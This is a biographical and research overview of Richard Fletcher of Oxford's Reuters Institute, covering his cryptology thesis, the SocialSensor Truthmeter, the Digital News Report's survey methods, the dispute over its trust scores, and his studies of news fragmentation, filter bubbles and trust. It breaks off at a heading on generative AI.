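# Richard Fletcher: career and research at the Reuters Institute, Oxford

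## From computer science to the study of news audiences

Richard Fletcher is a social scientist who studies how people get their news and what they think of it. He works at Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, where he is Deputy Director and runs the research team as Director of Research. He is best known as lead researcher and co-author of its Digital News Report, a yearly survey of news use and attitudes in many countries. He also co-writes yearly surveys on how the public uses and judges generative AI tools such as ChatGPT.

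The Reuters Institute is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. Its researchers compare journalism and news audiences across countries, and it runs programmes for journalists and news leaders. Besides the Digital News Report, Fletcher works on the institute's AI and the Future of News project and on research for the Oxford Climate Journalism Network, according to the University of Oxford's expert page, *Dr Richard Fletcher*. He is an Associate Fellow of Green Templeton College, Oxford.

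Fletcher studied computer science as an undergraduate and then worked in the field, according to his Reuters Institute profile, which omits the university and the employer. He then completed an MSc in Science, Medicine, Technology and Society at Imperial College London, followed by a PhD in Sociology at the University of Surrey.

Georgina Ferry asked Fletcher about this change of direction in January 2022, in an interview for the University of Oxford's oral history of its pandemic research. He said he hadn't planned it. When he was a student, few people thought data was especially important, but the social sciences later came to rely on it much more, and he found programming and handling data useful there in ways he had not foreseen.

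### A thesis about codes

His doctoral thesis, *Expertise as an Object*, examines British research in cryptology, the writing and breaking of codes, from 1970 to 2000, and its part in the "crypto wars" of the 1990s. These were political fights over public access to encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption protects online shoppers and private letters, but also criminals. John Major's government proposed to license "Trusted Third Parties", organisations that would sell encryption to the public but keep copies of the keys for the police and the intelligence agencies. The plan was unpopular, and Tony Blair's government eventually dropped compulsory licensing. It instead took the power to demand keys from people directly, through the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

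Fletcher criticized earlier accounts for describing the political argument while taking the experts' knowledge for granted. He wanted to know how researchers had produced that knowledge, whether it was a single body of knowledge, and what difference the answer made to the politics.

He combined two ideas. The first came from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who argued that expertise comes from long experience of working in a field, whatever a person's formal credentials. They call the kind that lets someone add to the field "contributory expertise". The second came from Annemarie Mol's study of how a Dutch hospital treated atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. Doctors in the clinic dealt with patients' pain on walking, while pathologists looked at thickened artery walls under a microscope. Mol argued that each set of practices "enacts", or brings into being, its own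 disease, rather than giving a different view of the same one, as is usually thought. In this vocabulary, an "object" is anything that exists, whether or not it takes up space.

So to treat expertise as an object is to ask which practices made it, and to expect that different practices will make different expertises. Fletcher found four:

- The National Physical Laboratory, a government research establishment, developed expertise in standards and accreditation schemes. Nobody drew on it in the crypto wars.
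- Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London that worked closely with industry, specialised in the mathematics behind cryptographic products. The government used this expertise for the technology underneath its proposals.
- Cambridge researchers studied how cryptography performs inside real security systems. The government left them out at first, and their expertise went into the opposition to its plans.
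- A group inside the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, produced expertise that was meant to stay secret. It helped to shape the proposals.

The GCHQ case matters most for his argument. Outsiders could not check the quality of the secret advice, so they speculated about the motives behind it. Fletcher used the term "problem of expert discrimination" for cases where the public cannot judge the expertise behind a decision. He also proposed a "Minimum Transfer Requirement", a test of whether decision-makers had adequately considered the available expertise.

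Mol went further and wrote that reality itself multiplies. Fletcher chose not to adopt this claim and used her vocabulary only for description. That seems right, since the finding that four groups knew different things and met different political fates does not depend on there being multiple realities.

No history of this research existed, so he assembled one. He worked through archives, made 22 successful Freedom of Information requests, and used the Wayback Machine, a store of old web pages, to recover the full record of a mailing list used for much of the political organising. He estimated that around 40 people had done such research in groups. He could name 24 of them, found contact details for 14, and interviewed nine. His computing background helped, because he wanted to know enough that scientists would not spend the interview teaching him the basics. He lists none of the nine as coming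 from GCHQ, the most secretive group, so his account of it relies on documents.

### SocialSensor

After his doctorate he looked for research posts and became a Junior Research Fellow in the journalism department at City University London. He told Ferry that he had never wanted to be a journalist. He was interested in society and people's relationship with the news media.

Fletcher's job at City was on SocialSensor, an EU-funded project in which ten institutions, including Yahoo, IBM and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, built software to help journalists use social media. Reporters had too many posts to read and not enough time to check them. Fake photographs of Hurricane Sandy had fooled news organisations in 2012, and some news organisations reported innocent people as suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013.

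*Giving computers a nose for news* (Thurman, Schifferes and colleagues, 2016), which Fletcher co-wrote, explains that the software followed 5,000 Twitter accounts, which the team called "newshounds", rather than all of Twitter. The team began with a "seed" list of accounts, such as those of journalists, and added the accounts that those people followed. This produced tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates, so the team scored them and kept the top 5,000. Among other things, an account earned 150 points for being on the seed list, 50 for sending at least ten tweets a day, 25 for having Twitter's "verified" badge and 5 for every seed account that followed it. From the selected accounts' posts, the software picked out topics that surged over a few hours or days, with a boost for those that mentioned people, places or organisations.

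With these accounts, the tool caught between 63 and 90 per cent of the most popular stories from a large database of online news publications. A list made up mostly of journalists ought to be good at predicting what journalists publish, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers concede that their tool reflected the media's own makeup. Of 300 newshounds examined on the British list, 63 per cent were mainstream media outlets or people who worked for them. Men held 52 per cent of the accounts, women 23 per cent, and institutions nearly all the rest, although the points system did not take gender into account. A more mixed seed list made little difference, because journalists post a lot and have large followings.

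Deciding whom to believe was harder. The project first tried to train software to tell fake images from real ones, using tweets about Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing. The software was right about 75 per cent of the time in controlled conditions, but did little better than guessing when the team trained it on one event and tested it on another. This was partly why SocialSensor ended up scoring the people who posted rather than the individual posts.

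### The Truthmeter

Fletcher, Schifferes and Thurman (2017) explain how that score worked in *Building the 'Truthmeter'*. The Truthmeter rated each Twitter account from 0 to 9 for credibility as a journalistic source, and a reporter could weigh this rating alongside the usual checks. Despite its name, it could not separate true from false. The first version gave equal weight to six measures: number of tweets, posting frequency, followers, accounts followed, retweets and mentions by others.

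To test the first Truthmeter, the researchers compared its scores with human judgements. Eight journalism students on master's courses at City scored 150 accounts on the same scale. The researchers told them to ignore the content of the tweets and to calibrate their marks with examples, such as a nine for the British prime minister. The students' average was 5.67 and the Truthmeter's was 5.71, but two sets of marks can have the same average and disagree about almost every account. For 82 per cent of accounts, the Truthmeter's score fell within two points of the students' average. Klout, an existing measure of online influence, did better, with 93 per cent. Its ranking of the accounts was also closer to the students', with a correlation of 0.80 against the Truthmeter's 0.69 (1 would mean an identical order).

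Asking the students about the biggest disagreements produced a more useful result. Several involved people who hardly used Twitter. One worked for the BBC and had posted only 11 tweets, so the software lowered his score, but a student trusted the account because people the student already followed were following it. Fletcher and his co-authors call this "relational" credibility, meaning that an account gains credibility from the people connected to it.

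They then revised the formula, dropping two of the old measures and adding the verified badge, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and how quickly an account had gained its followers. They also gave each measure a weight from 1 to 5. The badge and the speed of gaining followers got a 5, while the number of tweets got a 1.

On a subsample of about sixty accounts, all the new scores were within two points of the students' average, and 85 per cent were within one. The two-point test was easy to pass, however, because the students' marks for these accounts clustered around 6.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. A program that gave every account 6.7 would have passed it most of the time. The correlation with the students' marks is more informative. It was 0.64 for the weighted formula and 0.54 for an unweighted one, a modest gain. The paper does not include a second comparison with Klout.

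They also acknowledge as a weakness that the same eight students both inspired the changes and supplied the marks for judging them. The new formula still only counted followers, without taking into account who they were, which was what the students had cared about. The researchers left that for later work.

Journalists could use this work through an app, which showed fast-moving stories with related pictures, hashtags and posts, and by the end of the project covered Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Flickr and Google+, according to DW's *From EU Project to the App Store*. Users could search it and filter the results by time, place, popularity or trust. The SocialSensor system showed a credibility score beside each post, and users could click the contributor's name to see a breakdown of the score.

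### Oxford

The work at City led to a follow-up position at the Reuters Institute in 2015, and Fletcher has been there since. He became a Senior Research Fellow and led the research team for several years. He was also a co-investigator on the Digital News Project, which produces the Digital News Report, and on the Trust in News Project.

Fletcher probably became Director of Research in 2022. In the January interview he introduced himself as senior research fellow and team leader, but when the university put the recording online that November, as *Dr Richard Fletcher* (2022), it gave his new title. According to the Reuters Institute's announcement, the post put him in charge of the research team and all its publications, both the institute's own reports and its academic work. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a frequent co-author, was the institute's director at the time.

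In 2025 the Reuters Institute named him Deputy Director, and he kept his research post. He joined the senior management team, with a larger role in the institute's strategy, and he deputises for the director, Mitali Mukherjee. Under him, the research team has studied topics including generative AI, trust in news, audiences for climate news and the working conditions of British journalists.

Some of his work is for governments and parliaments. He has contributed to reports for the European Parliament and was co-rapporteur of the Council of Europe's expert committee on Increasing Resilience of Media, sharing responsibility for presenting its work. He also lists evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee among his publications and posts.

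He told Ferry he had also given evidence to an inquiry into the use of data during the pandemic, held by a committee whose full name he couldn't recall. His evidence drew on surveys that he and three colleagues ran in Britain between April and August 2020. They asked the same panel of people ten times, at two-week intervals, where they got information on the coronavirus and whether they trusted it. They were concerned, among other things, about people who followed almost no news about the virus and would not have trusted it if they had. As he remembered the figures, this group grew from about 5 per cent of people to roughly 15 per cent over the summer. The findings got a lot of press coverage and were mentioned at Prime Minister's Questions. He said a two-week cycle had sounded manageable, but as soon as they had written up one survey they had to start on the next.

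## How his news surveys work

The Digital News Report has a slower, yearly schedule. Researchers at the Reuters Institute design the questionnaire, the polling company YouGov runs it online in January and February, and the institute analyses the answers and publishes the report in mid-June. Fletcher described this routine in his University of Oxford interview with Ferry.

About two-thirds of the questions stay the same each year so the team can track changes. They cover behaviour, such as which news sources people use and how often, and attitudes, such as whether they trust the news. The rest cover new issues. Many long-running studies are repeated only every five years, but Fletcher said news habits were changing too fast for that. As he remembered it, about a quarter of people in many countries regularly got news on a smartphone in 2013, compared with around 70 per cent in some countries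 by early 2022.

Local partners help the Oxford team write questions and interpret the results, because the team doesn't claim to understand every country as well as the people who live there. One partner, the University of Navarra, produces its own report on Spain. In a few countries, the institute adds focus groups or interviews.

The fieldwork sometimes goes wrong. In 2018, people in fourteen countries could answer only on a desktop or laptop computer, and the Reuters Institute (2018) warned that this might have affected its figures on device use. In 2026, the institute found a problem with how the questionnaire presented social networks, so in March it asked those questions again in every market.

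The first edition, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2012* (2012), covered five countries: the UK, the US, Germany, France and Denmark. By 2015 the survey covered 12. It reached 46 markets in 2021 and 48 in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute (2026), with about 2,000 respondents in each. Almost 100,000 people answered the survey for the fifteenth edition, published on 16 June 2026.

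### Who writes it

Nic Newman, a former BBC journalist and digital strategist, created the report's approach and was lead author of the first 14 editions. Fletcher arrived in 2015, and the Reuters Institute (2015) credited him only with additional analysis in that year's main report.

He played a much larger part in a second report that year. For the *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2015 Supplementary Report*, Fletcher, Radcliffe and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 8,000 people in Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and urban Turkey. David Levy, then the institute's director, called Fletcher the report's "lead researcher and author". Fletcher also wrote the executive summary, which described how European countries were shifting to mobile news at different speeds. In the Czech Republic, for example, 83 per cent of respondents got news on a computer, compared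 with an average of 68 per cent across the 18 countries in that year's two reports. Google sponsored the supplement, and Levy stated that the authors and the institute were responsible for the analysis.

Fletcher lists every main edition of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* from 2016 to 2025 among his publications. In 2026 Jim Egan, a former chief executive of BBC World News, took over from Newman as lead author. Fletcher's chapter in the 2026 edition is about why television, newspapers and radio are losing their news audiences. Colleagues wrote the other chapters, including one on AI chatbots by Amy Ross Arguedas.

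### Panels, quotas and weights

YouGov finds respondents through online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In some markets it also uses other companies' panels. It then tries to make the sample resemble the population.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's adults are 55 or older, and a polling company wants a quota sample of 1,000 people. It sets quotas of 400 people aged 55 or older and 600 younger people, then invites panel members until it has filled both.

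Suppose older people are slow to reply, and the survey closes with 300 of them and 700 younger people. The company can correct this by weighting, which counts each older person as 1.33 people (400 divided by 300) and each younger person as 0.86 (600 divided by 700). If 80 per cent of the older respondents and 40 per cent of the younger ones watched television news that week, the raw figure is 52 per cent and the weighted figure is 56 per cent.

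Weighting by age corrects the share of older people in an online sample, but it can't add older people who never go online. Say a quarter of the country's older people are offline and 95 per cent of them watch television news, compared with 45 per cent of those who are online. The true figure for older people is then 57.5 per cent, but an otherwise accurate online sample would show 45 per cent. Weighting by age can't correct this because the sample contains nobody from the offline group to count more heavily.

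According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology* (2026), the survey sets quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education in all but five. In 13 markets, including the United States and much of Western Europe, it also sets quotas for how people voted in the last national election.

These surveys don't allow a conventional margin of error, which assumes a random sample where everyone has a known chance of selection. Nobody knows a particular person's chance of joining an opt-in panel, and someone who is never online has no chance. For a random sample of 2,000 people and a result of 50 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points.

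The institute uses a rule of thumb instead, and generally doesn't mention differences of two points or less. The Reuters Institute's *How we ask about trust in news brands* (2022) gives the difference normally needed as around three points for samples of about 2,000, which is roughly what the standard formula gives for two random samples of that size. The rule therefore guards against differences due to chance, but not against bias that arises because panel members differ from everyone else. Trends are probably more reliable than levels, since a bias that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out. But YouGov sometimes changes the mix of panels, so the bias may not stay the same.

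The survey tends to miss older and poorer people, which makes online news look more popular than it is, and television and print less popular. The error should be small in Northern and Western Europe, where typically over 95 per cent of people are online, but could be large in India, where 70 per cent are. The institute describes its samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as representing younger English speakers, and warns against treating their results as national.

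The surveys also rely on respondents to remember what they did, so their answers won't always match records of which sites they visited.

### The same people, ten times

The Digital News Report surveys a new sample each year, so it can measure changes in the public as a whole but can't follow individuals. If half the public trusts the news in both years, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of people lost trust while another tenth gained it. Researchers have to survey the same people twice to tell which happened.

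In 2020, Fletcher and his colleagues ran a British coronavirus panel, funded by the Nuffield Foundation. In April they had also surveyed six countries, chosen because they were at different stages of the pandemic. People there reported using much more news, as the team expected, but the team had not expected them to trust it more as well. The researchers called this a "rally around the news", after the way support for leaders tends to rise in a crisis. Fletcher tentatively suggested that trust rose because coverage of the virus had displaced some of the more partisan political news.

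The British panel began on 10 April, when news use was already high, so it mainly recorded the decline. Fletcher reported the results with Nielsen, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Felix Simon in the Reuters Institute's *Communications in the coronavirus crisis* (2020). Between mid-April and mid-August, the share of people who got news about the virus, on average, at least once a day fell from 79 to 55 per cent. Trust in news organisations as a source on the virus fell from 57 to 45 per cent. Trust in the government fell further, by 22 points, also to 45 per cent.

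The panel shrank from 2,823 respondents to 1,003 because the team did not invite anyone back who had missed a round. Those who remained included proportionally more women and older people, so the researchers weighted each round separately. Weighting can't correct for people's loss of interest in the topic, though. If people who were tired of coronavirus news were also more likely to quit the survey, the real decline was steeper than the measured one. Fletcher told Ferry that the team had thought about continuing, but the group would eventually have become too small to support claims about the population.

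The researchers called the group that had worried them the "infodemically vulnerable". Fletcher remembered its growth almost correctly. According to the published figures, it grew from 6 per cent in mid-April to 15 per cent, or an estimated 8 million people, in mid-August. Most of that growth came by late June, when the figure was about 14 per cent. By the last round, the group included 20 per cent of people under 35 and 14 per cent of everyone else.

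The definition of "infodemically vulnerable" was looser than the label, which suggests people almost cut off from the news. Respondents said on how many of the past seven days they had used each of nine kinds of source, such as television bulletins or newspaper websites, and the researchers added up the days. Anyone with a total below seven counted as a low user, and any trust score from 0 to 5 out of 10 counted as low. Someone who watched the evening news six days a week, used no other source and gave news organisations 5 out of 10 would have been "infodemically vulnerable". The researchers called their definition preliminary, but they used it in all ten rounds, so the group's growth is better established than its size.

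In the interview, Fletcher also recalled that the usual gaps in news use between groups had disappeared at the start of the pandemic. The published data support this for men and women, whose figures were 78 and 79 per cent in April. But the gap between people aged 55 or over and younger adults was already 12 points, and it doubled by the end of June.

### The dispute over trust scores

The Digital News Report also includes trust scores for individual news brands, usually 15 in each country. Respondents rate each brand's news from 0 to 10. The institute counts 6 to 10 as trust and 0 to 4 as distrust. It leaves out people who have never heard of the brand but includes those who have heard of it and never used it. Paul Farhi, a media writer at the *Washington Post*, complained that such surveys rarely ask when people last read or watched the outlet they are judging, as Poynter (2023) reported.

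The trust scores measure an outlet's reputation, which its enemies can damage without its journalism getting worse. The institute accepts that trust is not always a good guide to accuracy, fairness or quality, but its critics argue that publishing the scores can still do harm.

The most prominent critic is Maria Ressa, founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The authorities ordered Rappler to close in 2018, after President Rodrigo Duterte attacked it, and a court found Ressa guilty of "cyberlibel" in 2020. In the 2022 survey, 46 per cent of respondents trusted Rappler and 32 per cent distrusted it. In 2023 the figures were 47 and 33 per cent, the lowest trust and highest distrust of the Philippine brands listed.

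Ressa said that officials quoted the institute to attack Rappler. She resigned from its advisory board in 2022 and made this public in June 2023. In her resignation letter, quoted by Rappler (2023), she called the charts misleading and the abuse a natural consequence of a flawed approach. She argued that it was not enough to print a warning outside the chart that the scores were not a list of the most trusted brands. "The flaw is in the study itself," she wrote, according to Index on Censorship's *Journalism research has no integrity if it endangers journalists at risk* (2023).

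Gemma Mendoza had made a related argument in Rappler (2022), writing that the scores did not explain why people distrusted a brand and that the institute had not connected them to the disinformation campaigns against Rappler and the broadcaster ABS-CBN. Without that context, she wrote, the exercise was a popularity contest. She also noted that overall trust in news had risen in the Philippines while trust in news brands had declined. The two diverged again in the Reuters Institute's *Philippines* (2026), with overall trust down ten points to 28 per cent while trust in the major brands held steady.

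Nielsen, the institute's director, responded in 2022 that it was false and misleading to say the survey had found Rappler to be the country's least trusted outlet, since it covered only some brands. Writing for the Reuters Institute, he interpreted low scores for independent outlets as the "cost of courage". In *How we approached the Digital News Report 2023*, Nielsen (2023) apologised for the problems that the abuse had caused Ressa and her colleagues, but stood by the method. He wrote that state-controlled broadcasters and partisan outlets had also asked the institute to drop data about them, and that it had always refused. Oxford's rules on research integrity forbid leaving out inconvenient data.

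Yvonne Chua, a journalism professor who writes the report's Philippine page, took a position between the two. She agreed that "bad actors" had abused the scores and thought attacks on independent media were likely to lower those outlets' scores. But she described the study as a survey of perceptions and said the affected outlets should expose the misuse.

Nielsen is right that a survey covering 15 brands can't show which outlet a whole country trusts least. But a politician can still say truthfully that Rappler came last on Oxford's list in 2023. Nielsen's argument for publishing the scores is stronger, because an institute that removed scores for outlets it admired would find it hard to refuse other outlets that asked for the same.

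Ressa's complaint about the charts has held up well. The institute used to show the brands in a bar chart, in order of trust. It now uses an alphabetical table, explaining that some people had treated the chart as a ranking despite the institute's warnings. Readers can still rank the 15 brands themselves. The institute also prints each country's position in the World Press Freedom Index.

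## Research with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen on how people find news

Nielsen, who defended the trust scores, has written with Fletcher for about a decade. He is a Danish media scholar who directed the Reuters Institute from October 2018 until October 2024, when he became a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen. In *2024 Digital News Report out*, Nielsen (2024) wrote that he would keep working with the institute as a senior research associate, on AI and the Digital News Report among other things.

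An early article by Fletcher and Nielsen, *Paying for Online News* (2016), compared six countries. They then spent several years studying how people come across news, and in 2024 they began publishing surveys about generative AI. In *New article looking at search engines as example of "automated serendipity"* (2018), Nielsen credited Fletcher with leading the research on search engines and social media.

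Much of that research tests the popular fear that people get caught in "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers". The writer Eli Pariser warned in 2011 of filter bubbles, in which algorithms learn what people like and hide everything else from them. In an echo chamber, people mostly encounter views they already hold, whether because of algorithms or their own choices.

### A network of news outlets

Fletcher and Nielsen began by testing a broader worry, that people with so many outlets to choose from would split into small audiences with no news in common. For *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?* (2017), they used the 2016 Digital News Report survey in Denmark, France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. Respondents had ticked the outlets they used in the past week, on one list for online news and another for television, radio and print. The researchers kept the 14 most popular outlets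 in each country and counted how many people used both outlets in each pair.

Some audience overlap happens by chance. Suppose one outlet reaches 40 per cent of people and another reaches 20 per cent. If using one had nothing to do with using the other, 8 per cent of people would use both (0.4 × 0.2). If 12 per cent use both, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the researchers draw a link between the two outlets.

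They adapted this method from James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek, who had applied it to tracking data from the US. Surveys have much smaller samples, so Fletcher and Nielsen added a test of statistical significance. In a sample of 2,000, the expected 8 per cent would be 160 people, and a link would require about 178 shared users.

Fourteen outlets make 91 pairs. The network's "density" is the share of these pairs that are linked, from 0 (no links) to 1 (every outlet linked to every other). A low density means a fragmented audience.

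| Country | Online and offline combined | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| United States | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Denmark | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Online audiences overlapped more than offline ones in all six countries, although the difference was statistically significant only in Germany. This is good evidence that the internet had not broken up the audience for major outlets, but weaker evidence that it had made audiences overlap more.

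The researchers expected the most audience overlap in Denmark and the UK, which have strong newspapers and well-funded public broadcasters, but found the least there. They tentatively attribute this to the dominance of one broadcaster in each country. About 78 per cent of respondents in Denmark used DR, the same share in the UK used the BBC, and many of them used nothing else. In the US, the most popular outlet was Fox News, used by 37 per cent. So a British audience that looks fragmented on this measure may have a lot in common, because most of it gets news from the BBC.

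A dense network doesn't prove a shared culture either, because some people follow a lot of news and others hardly any, and the heavy users will push the overlap between almost any two outlets above chance. The researchers also point out that the 14 biggest outlets exclude small partisan sites, and that two people can use the same outlet without reading the same stories.

Fletcher and Nielsen won the 2018 Wolfgang Donsbach Outstanding Journal Article of the Year Award for this study. The prize comes from the Journalism Studies division of the International Communication Association (ICA), an academic society.

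### Social media and search engines

Incidental exposure may help explain the overlap online, as people who open Facebook to see their friends come across news as well. In *Are People Incidentally Exposed to News on Social Media?* (2018), Fletcher and Nielsen looked for this in surveys from Australia, Italy, the UK and the US. They excluded everyone who went to social media for news, then compared people who used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter for other reasons with people who used no social media.

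The social media users got news from significantly more online sources than non-users did, which is evidence against the idea that social media mainly narrows people's choice of news. The difference was larger for young people and those with little interest in news, and larger for YouTube and Twitter than for Facebook.

People's own impressions were less clear. In the Reuters Institute's *Social Media and Incidental Exposure*, 36 per cent of social media users agreed that they often saw news from sources they wouldn't normally use, while 27 per cent disagreed.

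In *Attracting the news*, Thorson (2020) criticised the assumptions behind this kind of research. She argued that calling exposure "incidental" suggests it is accidental, even though algorithms and the data platforms hold about people affect who is likely to see news. This is a fair objection to treating social media users as one group. The average number of sources could increase even if many people's feeds contain almost no news, and a survey that counts outlets doesn't measure what was in anyone's feed.

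Search engines are different because people who type in a news topic are already looking for news, and the algorithm only influences where they find it. In *Automated Serendipity* (2018), Fletcher and Nielsen used the 2017 survey from Germany, Spain, the UK and the US to compare people who had searched for a particular news story in the past week with people who had not. Searchers made up 12 per cent of respondents in the UK and about a quarter in Spain and the US. Searching for the name of a news site didn't count, because people who do that have already chosen their source.

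The researchers compared the two groups' news repertoires, meaning the sets of outlets they used, by counting the outlets, checking whether each person used at least one left-leaning and one right-leaning outlet, and measuring balance. To measure balance, they counted each person's left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and divided the smaller count by the larger. Someone with two of each scores 1, someone with four on the left and two on the right scores 0.5, and someone with outlets on only one side scores 0.

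Searchers used more outlets in all four countries and were more likely to use outlets from both sides. In the UK and Germany, 25 per cent of non-searchers did so, compared with just under half of searchers. Fletcher and Nielsen had predicted that searchers' repertoires would be less balanced, because search engines personalise results using people's past behaviour. They found the opposite in at least three countries (the article's introduction gives three, its abstract all four). They accounted for age, education, political leaning, interest in news and several other factors.

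Fletcher and Nielsen used the term "automated serendipity" for algorithms leading people to sources they would not otherwise have used. A single survey can't establish that algorithms have this effect, because people who search for stories may be curious in ways that a question about interest in news doesn't capture.

The measure of political variety is also easy to satisfy. The researchers classed an outlet as left- or right-leaning according to whether its audience was to the left or right of the country's average, so even an outlet with a mixed audience was assigned to one side. People who use more outlets are also more likely to include both sides by chance. Someone who picked two outlets at random from an evenly divided list would have a 50 per cent chance of getting both sides, and someone who picked four would have a chance of about 88 per cent. Search engines could therefore increase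 the measured variety by leading people to more outlets, without steering anyone towards the other side. That would still count as evidence against filter bubbles, but it doesn't show that people read opposing arguments or took them seriously.

### Checking the surveys against tracking

All these studies depend on people remembering where they got their news, and people are worse at this when they reach a story through a platform. In a study Nielsen described in 2018, Antonis Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen used passive tracking, which records the sites consenting people visit, and surveyed people after they had read a story to ask which outlet it came from. People who had gone directly to the outlet were far more likely to answer correctly than those who had come through a search engine or social media. Surveys may therefore miss some outlets people reach through platforms, which would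 make platform users' repertoires look smaller than they are.

In *More Diverse, More Politically Varied* (2021), Fletcher, Kalogeropoulos and Nielsen passively tracked web use in the UK, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory. They compared people who went straight to news sites with people who also arrived through search engines, social media and aggregators, which collect links from many outlets. People who used these services for news had a more diverse mix of news outlets, which supports the survey findings, but partisan outlets also featured more prominently in that mix.

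This second result complicates the case against filter bubbles. Someone who reads BBC News and adds a fiercely left-wing site and a fiercely right-wing one is outside the bubble Pariser described, but may end up reading angrier news. Tracking also has its own limits, because it can't record the reading of print newspapers and can count a visit of a few seconds as use.

### Polarised audiences

In *How polarized are online and offline news audiences?*, Fletcher, Cornia and Nielsen used the 2017 survey data from twelve countries to find out whether people on the left and right use different outlets. They gave each left-leaning respondent a value of −0.5, each centrist 0 and each right-leaning respondent 0.5. An outlet's score was its audience's average minus the average for the national sample. The Guardian scored −0.17, the BBC 0.00 and the Daily Mail 0.18.

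They then measured how widely each country's outlets were spread, giving larger outlets more weight, and expressed the result as a percentage of the maximum. A country with two outlets, one used by everybody on the left and the other by everybody on the right, would score 100 per cent. If each outlet drew equally from both sides, the country would score 0, even if nobody used both outlets.

The US was the most polarised at 32 per cent, followed by the UK at 23, France and Spain at 20, and Italy at 17. Poland and Australia were at about 15 and the Netherlands at 12. Finland, the Czech Republic and Germany were at about 9, and Ireland was lowest at 7. Online audiences were more polarised than offline ones in eight of the twelve countries and less polarised in the other four, mostly by small margins.

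These results limit what we can conclude from the earlier network. The US ranked second of six countries for audience overlap and first of twelve for polarisation. Americans evidently share outlets more than chance predicts while still dividing along political lines. The researchers regard even the US polarisation figure as modest because it is a third of the maximum. But no country is likely to come near 100 per cent, so the comparison between countries is more informative.

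It also suggests that the internet is not the main cause. People in all twelve countries use much the same search engines and social networks, yet the American score is more than four times the Irish one. The researchers think that history, political culture and strong public broadcasters probably matter, but they didn't test these explanations. The institute repeated the exercise in 2022 in *Have news audiences become more polarised over time* and found little change since 2016, although some outlets' audiences had shifted markedly.

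Google UK funded the twelve-country study through its Google News Initiative. Google has an interest in research on whether search engines divide people, so independent confirmation is worth having. Fletcher and Nielsen cite some independent support from Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2016), who examined the web histories of 50,000 Americans and found that people who used search engines and social media saw more material from the opposite side of politics.

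### How many people live in echo chambers?

In *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers in Different Countries?* (2021), Fletcher, Craig Robertson and Nielsen used surveys from seven countries to estimate how many people got their online news exclusively from partisan outlets on one political side. They put the figure at only around 5 per cent of people online, with a larger share in the US. People who used no online news at all usually outnumbered this group.

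The same three researchers and Amy Ross Arguedas then reviewed the wider evidence for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation* (2022). They concluded that echo chambers are much less common than people assume and that research does not support the filter bubble hypothesis. They reported estimates that 6 to 8 per cent of the UK public are in partisan online news echo chambers. The review includes their own studies, so it isn't a fully independent check on those studies.

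Even a few per cent of an audience can be a lot of people. Six per cent of 50 million adults would be 3 million, and a group that size could matter in politics if its members were unusually active. The estimates also cover only news outlets, not what people hear from friends, politicians or influencers, who may be just as one-sided.

### Changing habits and trust

Fletcher and Nielsen have also studied why people trust the news. Their article "Ritual reinforcement: habit, emotion, and identity as attributes of trust in news" won Fletcher his second Donsbach award in 2025 (Reuters Institute, 2025). Ross Arguedas led the work, and Camila Mont'Alverne and Benjamin Toff were the other co-authors. The article came from a project in Brazil, India, the UK and the US and used focus groups and interviews (University of Copenhagen, *Rasmus Kleis Nielsen receives two international research awards*,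 2025). It argues that trust depends partly on people's routines, emotional ties and identity, so better reporting may not be enough to win it back.

Fletcher, Andı and colleagues studied the subject using far more data in *The link between changing news use and trust* (2024), which drew on 667,001 responses to 333 Digital News Report surveys from 46 countries between 2015 and 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that "you can trust most news most of the time".

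On average, trust fell by only about 0.08 points over the whole period. It declined in 24 countries, including the UK and Germany, rose in 13, and showed no clear trend in nine. Trust fell most in Chile, by about half a point, and rose by almost a full point in Kenya.

Television viewers were more trusting than other people in 89 per cent of the surveys. People who got news on social media were less trusting in 21 per cent of the surveys and more trusting in 7 per cent, with no significant difference in the rest.

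The researchers then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting national differences, such as how people understand "trust". Trust tended to fall in years when fewer people watched television news and more people got news on social media. A drop of three percentage points in television use went with a fall in trust of about 0.025 points, and a rise of the same size in social media use went with a fall of about 0.016.

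These effects are small but cumulative. Between 2015 and 2023, weekly use of television news in the US fell from 64 to 48 per cent, and use of social media for news rose from 40 to 48 per cent. By the study's estimates, those changes together would go with a fall in trust of about 0.17 points. The reverse happened early in the pandemic, when television audiences grew and trust rose.

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, helped fund this study, and its results reflect poorly on social media. The researchers suggest that some of the benefits in Fletcher and Nielsen's earlier work may have a downside, because people who come across more outlets also see more disagreement and more attacks on journalists, and may trust the news less as a result. In countries with little press freedom, the effects of both television and social media began to reverse, perhaps because television there is less impartial.

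The study can't show whether people lose trust because they stop watching television news or stop watching because they have lost trust. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust*, which surveyed 1,294 people four times around the 2022 French election, found effects in both directions.

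## How he came to study public attitudes to generative AI

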